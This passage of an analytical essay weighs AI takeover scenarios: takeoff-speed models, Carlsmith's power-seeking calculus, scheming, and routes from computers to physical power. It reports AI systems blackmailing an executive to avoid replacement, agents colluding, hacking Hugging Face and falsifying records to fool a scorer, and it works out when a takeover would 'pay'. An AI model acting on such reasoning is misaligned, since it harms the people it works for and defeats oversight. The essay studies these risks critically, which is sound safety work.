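A fast takeoff turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose one company is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If the amount of work an AI can do doubles every six months, the leader's AI can do about 1.26 times as much as the rival's. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader's AI can do about 20 times as much. Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a widening gap would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

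A fast takeoff also leaves people less time to notice a problem. When progress is slow, an AI that deceives people clumsily will probably come before one that deceives them well, and researchers can learn from the clumsy one. It may be out of date within weeks if progress is fast.

"Brain-in-a-box" needs both effects, because its AI has to overpower everyone else before anyone reacts. *AI 2027* relies mostly on the shortage of time. Its Chinese AI stays close enough to Agent-5 in capability to bargain with it, so neither has a decisive strategic advantage over the other. The committee has inconclusive evidence and a lead of only two months. With a lead of five years, it would probably not have taken the same risk.

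Other stories don't need a fast takeoff. In the first part of "What failure looks like", people hand over decisions gradually, so the danger is never concentrated in a single moment. None of Carlsmith's six premises is about speed either. A slow takeoff should lower some of his probabilities, since people would have longer to correct their mistakes, but it would not reduce any to zero.

### A simple model of the feedback loop

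The usual argument for a fast takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so the explosion might not happen.

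A small model shows what the outcome depends on. Let A be the AI's capability, measured by how much research it can do in a day, and let R be all the research that anyone has done so far. Suppose that

A = R^r

where the exponent r describes how well research pays off. If r is 1, doubling the total amount of research doubles capability. If r is less than 1, doubling the research less than doubles capability. Now let AI do all the research, so that research accumulates at a rate equal to the AI's capability:

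dR/dt = A

To double A, the total R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). When r is 1.2, that factor is 1.78, so each doubling of capability takes 1.78 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI doing the research is now twice as productive, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last (1.78/2 = 0.89). When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much new research as the one before, and about 35% more time (2.69/2 = 1.35).

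The table shows how these differences add up if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as capable.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 10 days | 1 year 9 months |

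Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which other researchers derived from past progress in three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of AI taking over all the research. But they call the uncertainty substantial. The data come from years when people did most of the research and companies kept buying more chips, so r could be quite different once AI does the work on a fixed number of chips. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed earlier estimates and found the evidence for runaway growth inconclusive, but strong enough to justify preparing for it.

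Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that such an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They give only about a 20% chance to more than ten years of progress in the same time. A story that needs a decade of progress in a year therefore assumes a pace that even these proponents of the idea think unlikely.

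When r is above 1, the model also predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, because the doublings get shorter so quickly. For r = 1.2, that time is about nine times the length of the first doubling. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He takes it as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality at some earlier point, much as a model of exponential population growth fails when food runs out. He also shows that growth can only become infinitely steep if the time each round of the loop takes shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can now take three months or more. If every round took at least that long, AI might still improve alarmingly fast, but in jumps, with a pause after each in which people could test the new system.

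### What the model leaves out

The model has only one input, the AI's own work. Real AI research also needs compute, meaning computer chips and the time to run them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only about 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing those chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

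How much this matters depends on the size of the experiments. If an idea that works in a small model usually works in a large one, researchers can test thousands of ideas with little compute. If they have to test ideas at nearly full size, the experiments need more compute with each generation of models. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, replies that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, and could continue to.

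There may also be tasks that AI cannot do. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work at a company and does it instantly, while people do the remaining 10% at their old speed. The company then works ten times as fast, and improving the AI won't make it any faster until the AI can do the other 10%. Some improvements also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already runs at 50% efficiency, which nobody can make more than twice as efficient. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the research for a while, and then further progress depends on the other parts.

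Data can run short too. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate their own practice problems because a computer can check the answers. Data is slower to get in biology, where finding out whether a drug works requires giving it to people and waiting for the results.

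### Whether research needs more than minds

Some critics of takeover stories doubt that more or cleverer researchers would speed up progress much. The number of scientific papers published each year has grown enormously since the 1950s, but scientific progress has not obviously sped up. Europe's Scientific Revolution did not begin because the population suddenly rose. Several people have often made the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that what had been missing was an earlier idea or a better instrument, not clever people. On this view, progress depends largely on data, equipment and institutions, which an AI cannot improve by thinking alone.

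These critics also distrust the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself in about a day to play Go better than any human. It could play millions of games against itself because the rules of Go are complete and the winner is always clear, but a scientist cannot learn about nature this way.

Kokotajlo has replied that the number and ability of researchers are still major factors, even if not the only ones. If a discovery depends on earlier ideas, AIs that think and communicate much faster than people will also reach those ideas much faster. He also argues that intelligence can partly replace experiments. Someone who knows exactly what to look for needs fewer attempts, just as an engineer building a familiar machine needs fewer than one building the first of its kind.

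He is probably right that some trade-off of this kind exists, but nobody has measured it for minds far more capable than ours, and it probably differs between fields. The critics' argument is strong for medicine and physics, where experiments involve cells or particle accelerators, but weaker for AI research, because an AI can run most experiments on a computer and see the results quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so an AI could become superb at making algorithms more efficient while remaining mediocre at politics or biology. A storyteller who uses the loop to reach superintelligence therefore has to explain how the AI also acquires the skills a takeover requires. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that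 a narrow AI could invent a way of learning from very few examples, which would then help it with everything else.

### High scores and a familiar world

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher paid by the group behind *AI 2027* to criticise its later scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, says the scenario accepts the idea of a sharp takeoff too uncritically. He thinks that if people had seen the test scores of today's AI systems ten or twenty years ago, they would have imagined a transformed world, perhaps one in which AI had already made sweeping scientific discoveries or wiped out most office jobs. The world has changed much less than that. Anyone who predicts a sudden jump in the power of AI should explain why its effects over the next decade will not also fall short of expectations.

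Ngo offers several possible reasons for the gap. AI systems may rely more on memorisation than people do, so they do well on tests that resemble their training and worse elsewhere. Companies may be slow to use them because one step in a process still needs a person. His favourite explanation is that the work of many clever individuals doesn't automatically add up to progress. He points to psychology, where able researchers have spent years discovering that many of the field's published results were wrong. He expects that within 10 to 20 years, control over AI will be about as important in world politics as control over the American or Chinese military is today. That would be very fast by historical standards but much slower than in *AI 2027*.

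Kokotajlo answers that AI companies' use of AI in their own research is a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. This is a good reply to anyone who infers a slow takeoff from the slow spread of AI through hospitals and law firms, because AI could speed up its own development inside a single company. It is less convincing against Ngo's favourite explanation. If the work of thousands of clever psychologists can fail to add up to much progress, so might the work of thousands of AI researchers, human or not.

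### The dates in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues published a timeline model alongside their story, and a critic who writes under the name titotal criticized it in detail. One version of the model extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. This is nearly the same pattern as r = 1.2 in the simple model. All the doublings together then take ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four months, the AI can do tasks of any length after 40 months, whether it started with tasks of one second or one hour. The assumed shape of the curve therefore largely determines the date, and titotal found little evidence for that shape.

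Kokotajlo replied that the group had worked on the story and the models in parallel for months. He had first chosen 2027 based on general arguments about training and a much cruder model. Later modelling and new evidence moved his own median to 2028. The group kept the original dates because 2027 still seemed plausible and rewriting the story would have taken a long time without changing its implications. They used their takeoff model mostly as a sanity check.

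This answer means that a mistake in the model, such as those titotal criticizes, does not refute the story's dates, because they came mainly from somewhere else. It also limits how much the model supports those dates, so readers who found them convincing because they seemed to rest on a detailed calculation should trust them less.

### What people have measured so far

METR, a research organisation, tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.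 A correction in March 2026 reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR estimates that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested that same month, has a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

So progress on these tasks has clearly sped up, but METR can no longer say by how much. A 16-hour horizon means less than it seems to. An AI that fails half the time would complete ten such tasks in a row about once in a thousand attempts, although it could do much better if it noticed its failures and tried again. The tasks also have clear measures of success, which much real research lacks.

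A rising horizon does not show that the feedback loop is responsible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI can progress rapidly without amplifying its own progress. Self-amplification can also begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Over the years that METR's measurements cover, AI companies also hired many more people and bought many more chips, which could explain much of the trend.

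Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tried to measure the loop more directly. It estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude does with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the estimate measures how much of the work Claude does, not how fast the work goes. A company could give a quarter of its research to AI and finish no sooner if the other three quarters took as long as before.

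In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop can sustain itself, meaning whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In their data, making algorithms about 15% more efficient raises the score by one point, and 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. A one-point improvement in AI is therefore enough to produce the next only if it makes research at least 15% more productive.

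They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these numbers, each point of improvement leads to roughly 0.6 of another point, which leads to a still smaller gain, and the process dies out unless people keep adding to it.

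This is the most useful estimate available, but the conclusion could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the figure would be about 4% per point. On the other hand, they assume algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cite an estimate of ten times. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. They also believe the gain per point has been rising, in which case an average since early 2025 understates the present figure. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

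A reader can therefore treat a takeoff within the next few years as plausible, but the evidence is not strong enough to call it probable. There is even less evidence about whether a takeoff would reach superintelligence before it met one of the limits described above.

### Grading *AI 2027* against events

Kokotajlo and colleagues compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. They later revised the estimate upward. Kokotajlo has also pointed out that some things moved faster than in the story, including AI companies' revenue growth.

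From April 2025, when the story came out, to the end of 2027 is about 33 months. At 65% of the pace, the same events would take about 50 months and end around the middle of 2029. But this calculation assumes a constant pace, while in the story the pace changes once AI does most of the research. The pace in 2025 therefore doesn't settle whether a fast takeoff will follow.

The scenario deserves credit for predictions that were specific enough to be wrong and have turned out much better than most people would have expected. However, this record is weak evidence for the takeover. The "slowdown" and "race" endings share the same events until late 2027, so correct predictions about 2025 support both equally and give no reason to prefer the one in which nearly everybody dies.

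The early predictions also concern different things from the later ones. A forecaster can predict revenue or test scores a year ahead by extending existing trends and adjusting them, but there is no trend to extend for whether an AI will develop hidden goals or whether a government will hand it weapons. Someone who gets the early predictions right may therefore just be good at extending trends.

### Which arguments about speed each side relies on

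People who disagree about AI risk disagree rather lopsidedly about how fast AI will improve. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI on the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to break each opinion into a conclusion and the chain of premises behind it, including unstated ones. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196.

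Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and the rest neutral. Koçak and colleagues grouped chains that relied on the same mechanism. They found eight optimistic mechanisms in 21 chains and five pessimistic ones in 35 chains about how quickly decisive AI capability could emerge.

Ten of the 21 optimistic chains rest on the argument that current AI is narrow and there is no credible path to superintelligence any time soon. Very few address the feedback loop itself. Two include the claim that the necessary computing infrastructure takes years to build, and only one includes the claim that a self-improving AI would run into bottlenecks as science has. These are probably the best arguments against a fast takeoff. The argument about narrow AI has aged worst, since many of the podcast interviews took place before AI systems could write useful programs.

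The pessimists mostly talk about relative speed. In eleven chains, technology is outgrowing human wisdom and oversight; in ten, self-improving AI will escape control; and in nine, AI is advancing faster than safety research. Most of this could be true without a fast takeoff. If safety research barely moves, even slow progress in AI will outpace it. So showing that superintelligence is thirty years away does not answer a pessimist who thinks thirty years will not be enough.

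These counts show only what guests on one podcast chose to say, and a popular argument can still be a bad one. But comparing individual speakers shows how much can depend on how fast AI improves. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Koçak and colleagues traced four disagreements between the two men to a single one about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

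## Checking why the AI would seek power and go uncorrected

However fast AI improves, people lose control to it only if it acts against their wishes. A takeover story therefore has to explain where the AI's motive came from and why its developers failed to remove it. In most of these stories nobody tells the AI to seek power, so the motive must be something that ordinary training could produce by accident.

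An AI has a "motive" or "goal" in this sense if it chooses between plans and its choices reliably favour some results over others. It does not need to have feelings.

### Why power helps with most goals

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea that power helps with almost any goal, and Bostrom developed it. Switching an AI off or changing its goal would stop it from achieving its original goal, whether that was to cure malaria or to win at chess. The idea is called instrumental convergence because very different goals lead to the same means. Carlsmith relies on it in his six premises.

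Training can produce unwanted goals because it rewards results, and an AI can often get the same result in several ways. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives an example from its own training. An AI that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach the original and copied it. The automatic grader rewarded this, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. The storyteller still has to explain how an AI would go from cheating on a programming task to wanting to rule the world.

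### Carlsmith's conditions for a takeover attempt

In the 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith asks what would have to be true before an AI would rationally try to take over.

The AI would need to be able to plan, that is, to search through possible actions, compare their results and carry out the one it prefers. A language model may write an excellent plan without using planning to choose its words. The AI would also have to stick to its plan, which most people fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym every day.

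The AI would have to understand its situation well enough to see that a takeover was possible, and then consider one. It might not, just as a person going to get coffee doesn't first consider taking over the world. Carlsmith suggests that developers might one day be able to filter out such plans before the AI considers them.

The AI would also have to care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period. If it only wants to deliver a coffee within five minutes, a takeover that takes a month wouldn't help. Carlsmith calls this a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI will care about the entire future. Companies have reason to train AI on tasks that last a week or a year, such as running a business, but that doesn't obviously make it care about the next million years.

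Most of these conditions also describe a good assistant, which companies are trying to build. Someone who expects AI never to meet them has to expect those companies to fail or to decide not to build one.

That leaves the balance of incentives, which Carlsmith divides into five factors:

- how much the AI values the best option that doesn't involve a takeover
- how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover
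- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks the attempt is to succeed
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it

### The same goal at different odds

Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove as many mathematical theorems as possible. If it works for its owners, it will prove 60,000. If it seizes the world's computers, it will prove 100,000. If it tries to seize them and fails, its owners will switch it off and it will prove none.

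If a takeover attempt has a 10% chance of success, it would yield 10,000 theorems on average, so the AI keeps working for its owners. At 90%, the average rises to 90,000 and the AI makes the attempt. Its goal is the same in both cases, but someone who had only observed it when the chance was 10% would have seen it behave like a loyal assistant.

In general, let C be the value of cooperating, S the value of a successful takeover and F the value of a failed one. If S is greater than F, an attempt pays when the chance of success, p, satisfies

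p > (C − F) / (S − F)

The table shows how this threshold changes with the other factors. The values are in thousands of theorems, and a failed attempt is always worth zero.

| Situation | Value of cooperating | Value of a successful takeover | A takeover pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| The AI objects to the lying that a takeover requires | 60 | 80 | 75% |
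| The owners give it more computers | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| The owners plan to replace it next week | 5 | 100 | 5% |

Developers can make an AI less likely to try to gain power, even if its goals are imperfect, by treating it well, training it to dislike lying, or making success harder. But if the AI becomes more capable and nothing else changes, it may eventually have enough reason to try.

Carlsmith's main conclusion is that the classic argument depends on an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only task was to make at least one paperclip, and which took over the world to keep checking that it had succeeded. If this AI is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, a takeover can raise its confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points, so even a 1% risk that a failed attempt would destroy the paperclip makes takeover a bad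 plan.

The more ways an AI has to take over, the less likely its objections to particular actions are to rule out all of them. If it refuses to lie but has hundreds of routes, one may involve no lying, or nothing that the AI counts as lying. But if every route requires deception, even a fairly crude aversion to deception might be enough to stop it.

Some readers thought the essay too hopeful. One expected an AI's values to overlap so little with ours that cooperation would be worth almost nothing to it. If so, it would gamble on poor odds, just like the AI that is about to be replaced. How much a superintelligence would value cooperation is probably the most important unknown in the calculation, and nobody can measure it yet.

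### Whether an AI could get what it wants lawfully

Matthew Barnett, another reader, doubts that a takeover would be rational even if it were easy. An AI that wants paperclips could sell its services and use the money to buy an enormous number of paperclips. War is wasteful, and other AIs with something to lose would resist. He also points out that he doesn't fully share the values of most people on Earth, yet they haven't used force to take away his power.

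Kokotajlo replied that a takeover doesn't have to be violent or illegal, since AIs might spread an ideology so persuasive that people willingly give up everything to serve them. Barnett accepted that his argument does not cover a peaceful and lawful transfer of control. His comparison with human society is also weaker than it looks, because no individual human is strong enough to overpower everyone else. When one society was much stronger than another, as in many colonial conquests, the possibility of trade often failed to protect the weaker one.

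Philosophers have questioned instrumental convergence itself. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the mathematical results meant to support it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea, but concludes that it may predict little, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options would give it more power unless we already know its goals. The idea is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. This agrees with Carlsmith's conclusion, and it means that a story about a moderately capable AI needs much more detail about what that AI wants.

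### Whether a hidden AI would give itself away

Proponents use the same reasoning to check each other's stories for consistency. An AI that hides its aims because it is still too weak to win has no reason to do obvious harm, since people would notice and retrain it.

Kokotajlo said one alternative version of *AI 2027* became implausible from early 2028. Another reader, discussing its flaws, distinguished between Agent-4 as a delinquent and as a spy. If it misbehaves openly, like a delinquent, its developers can easily notice and train the misbehaviour away. A spy would behave well until it was ready to take over.

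The race ending of *AI 2027* mostly passes this test. Its AIs kill nobody until 2030, when robots can do the work people used to do. Agent-4 takes a risk earlier by sabotaging research, but that research might have exposed it. A story would fail the test if a secretive AI crashed the stock market in its first month and gained nothing by it.

A spy AI can still have reasons to act early. It may expect its owners to replace it, or it may overestimate its chances of success. A storyteller who gives such a reason can include early harm, but then has to explain why people didn't correct the AI afterward.

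### Whether anyone could refute a hidden motive

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that such claims are untestable. This objection is hardest to answer when the AI's motive is hidden, because bad behavior would be taken as a sign of misalignment, while an AI that behaves well may be pretending.

Good and bad behaviour in a test can't both support the story that an AI has a hidden motive. If bad behaviour makes a hidden motive more likely, good behaviour must make it less likely. How much less depends on how often the test would catch an AI that was hiding something. Suppose we start with a 30% chance that an AI has a hidden motive, and we use a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 60% of hiding AIs and this one passes, the chance falls to about 15%. If the test catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance to about 28%. Defenders of the story should therefore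 list tests that have a decent chance of catching a hiding AI.

Such tests exist, at least in outline. Years of readable and mostly faithful AI reasoning with no sign of a hidden plan would count against the story, as would a long record of AIs behaving equally well when they believed nobody was watching. If no weaker AI ever made a clumsy attempt at deception, we should expect fewer skilful attempts later.

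After an incident, investigators can also trace the behaviour to its cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the AIs in similar situations, search the training data, and remove parts of it to see what changes. If removing a few badly designed tasks stopped the behaviour, that would favour an ordinary explanation over a deep drive for power.

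No test yet lets a developer show that an AI has no harmful goals. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) advises developers to rely mostly on showing that the AI is unable to carry out such goals, or that they could control it if it tried. It advises against basing the safety case mainly on the AI's good intentions, because there is little agreement on how to demonstrate them.

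### Counting the possible goals

A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines the argument that schemers are likely because almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, while only a narrow range of goals would make it do what its developers want for its own sake. On this argument, if training produced a goal at random, that goal would probably lead to scheming.

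Training does not pick at random, however. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with a good comparison: most ways of arranging car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to think a particular car won't work. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a related objection in 2024. Far more neural networks would memorise their training examples and fail on everything else than would learn the general pattern. If we judged by counting networks, we would expect training to almost never work, but it works very well.

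These objections show that counting possible goals proves little by itself. Carlsmith agrees that training can outweigh the count, and that training might work against schemers because they have to spend extra effort reasoning about when to pretend. He still finds the number of goals that could lead to scheming worrying. A manufacturer can find out whether a car works by driving it, but a schemer behaves well when tested. If an honest AI and a scheming one behave identically in training, they get the same rewards, so something else has to determine which of them training produces. It could be the extra reasoning that scheming requires, or which of the two goals is simpler to learn. Carlsmith says it is an open question whether developers can select strongly enough for good motives, and that experiments will have to answer it.

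### Blackmail and covert actions in experiments

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, which tested 16 models from several companies in invented workplaces. In the best-known scenario, an AI that handled a company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Instructions not to blackmail anyone reduced the rate, but not to zero. In a summary reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic wrote that models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage to pursue their goals. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

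The study shows that an AI can choose to do harm without being asked, and that the threat of replacement can be enough to prompt it, as the last row of the table would suggest. It doesn't show that training had given these models a lasting desire for power, because the experimenters supplied the conflict. They also made harm nearly the only way out and put all the relevant facts close together. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test. We therefore can't infer from the 96% rate how often an AI would blackmail someone in an actual office.

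In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, published a study on training AI models not to take covert actions. An AI acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a set of principles against deception and trained them to reason about these before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

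This gives some hope that developers can correct a bad motive. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may come from models recognising tests. The study shows that ordinary training had left a tendency to deceive and that further training greatly reduced how often it appeared. We can't tell from it how much of that tendency would return in a situation that looked nothing like a test.

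### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran several of its models on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which an AI must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that each work on a task alone, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

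The most detailed account of their motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into anything, but they believed an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how the scorer worked that would help them fool it.

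METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 in obtaining shared computer systems or login details. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. These figures come from AI agents that read the transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to check the results closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the experiment, did most of this reading. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions and puts less emphasis on the scorer. The two accounts are similar, since most of the agents showed both interests.

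This is the best real example so far of instrumental convergence. In pursuing a narrow goal, the agents sought information, access and allies that nobody had offered them. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed it gave up the idea. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried.

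The incident is much weaker evidence of a desire for lasting control. Some agents falsified parts of their records, but in the cases METR saw, they did it to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. In the terms of the argument about *AI 2027*, the agents were delinquents rather than spies, because a spy that hoped to take over in 2030 would not have drawn attention to itself by attacking a well-known company. METR did warn that it might have missed subtler deception, and it did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

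The agents' sacrifices are harder to dismiss. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others, and some passed on their notes before their time ran out. A story therefore may not need a single AI with a very long time horizon, because a group can continue a project longer than any of its members can.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that after another jump of the same size, agents could be motivated to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. One commenter suggested that the agents had simply been trying very hard to complete their task. METR's findings fit this explanation better, though it is not very reassuring, because an AI that tries hard enough may treat its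 supervisors as another obstacle. Cotra's estimate rests on a comparison between two points in time, and the next jump may well be smaller.

OpenAI later reviewed how it had trained the models. It found that cheating had become more common during training and that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. The agents' written reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. They did little to hide their behaviour from people, but it went uncorrected, and OpenAI found much of the evidence only when it went back to look. A takeover story can therefore explain why nobody corrected the AI in time without assuming that the AI was exceptionally good at deception.

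### Whether today's AI is mostly compliant

Most AI systems do what people ask nearly all the time, and some critics take this as evidence that present training works. OpenAI makes a limited version of this argument about the Hugging Face incident, which it calls an "outlier scenario". It blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that worked for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. The models were also running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

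The numbers from the incident support both sides. The 700 attackers were a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Most of the others may have behaved well only because they never found the board.

A factor of 100 is a large improvement, but its value depends on how often people use the system. If an AI misbehaved in 5% of difficult tasks without the safeguards and in 0.05% with them, a million such tasks would still produce 500 cases. Whether one of those cases could grow into a takeover depends on what the AI could access and who was monitoring it.

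The record of compliance also comes almost entirely from AIs that could not have taken over if they had tried. It is strong evidence that they will go on being useful in similar conditions, but much weaker evidence about an AI like the theorem prover, which cooperates when a takeover has a 10% chance of success and stops cooperating when the chance is 90%.

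## Checking how the AI gets from computers to physical power

An AI that is ready to seize power is still a program running on somebody else's computers. To control anything physical, it must first get money, people or machines, and a takeover story should explain how. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A story may assume a future AI has all these skills, but the AI would still need things that skill can't supply immediately, such as steel and electricity.

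### Six routes to physical power

Takeover stories usually combine several of six main routes to physical power. The times in the table are rough judgements for an AI at least as capable as a skilled professional.

| Route | What the AI must obtain | How long it takes | Who could notice | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | An account its developers don't control, and something to sell or steal | Days to months | Banks, tax offices, victims of theft | Authorities freeze the money, or the human who holds the account keeps it |
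| Persuasion | Regular contact with people who make decisions | Minutes to shift an opinion, months or years to win trust | Colleagues, rivals, journalists | The effect wears off, or the AI can't reach the right people |
| Hacking | A flaw in a system worth controlling | Hours to months | Security staff | Defenders disconnect the system, or it controls nothing physical |
| Recruited humans | Money, threats or a cause | Days for an errand, years for a loyal organisation | The recruits, their families, the police | One recruit refuses or talks |
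| Robots and factories | Land, materials, power and many suppliers | Years | Neighbours, suppliers, inspectors | A missing part stops production |
| Weapons | Control of existing weapons, or the means to make new ones | Very little if people have already put the AI in charge of them, years for a new design | Armed forces, intelligence agencies | A human has to approve their use, or the new design fails |

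Criminals already make money online, deceive people, break into computers and hire accomplices, so a capable AI could probably do the same. But this would mostly give it influence over things that people own. Robots and factories would give it physical power of its own, but they are slow to build and hard to hide. That is why people hand the machines over to the AI in many stories, including *AI 2027*.

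An AI could earn money by trading or writing software and have a human partner hold it. Critics of takeover stories point out that governments can freeze assets and block transfers, and could blockade and sanction any territory the AI controlled. The critics add that an AI would need considerable effort to become as powerful as Vladimir Putin, who still has trouble achieving his goals.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked a real company's systems, but that kind of break-in yields files and computing time. To cut off a city's electricity, an AI would need a flaw in that city's grid. To run the grid for itself, it would also need the engineers to keep working.

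### Recruiting people and keeping them loyal

Hiring someone for an errand is easy, since people already collect parcels and rent offices for employers they never meet. But a takeover that depends on human labour needs many people to obey for months or years, perhaps after they begin to suspect who is giving the orders.

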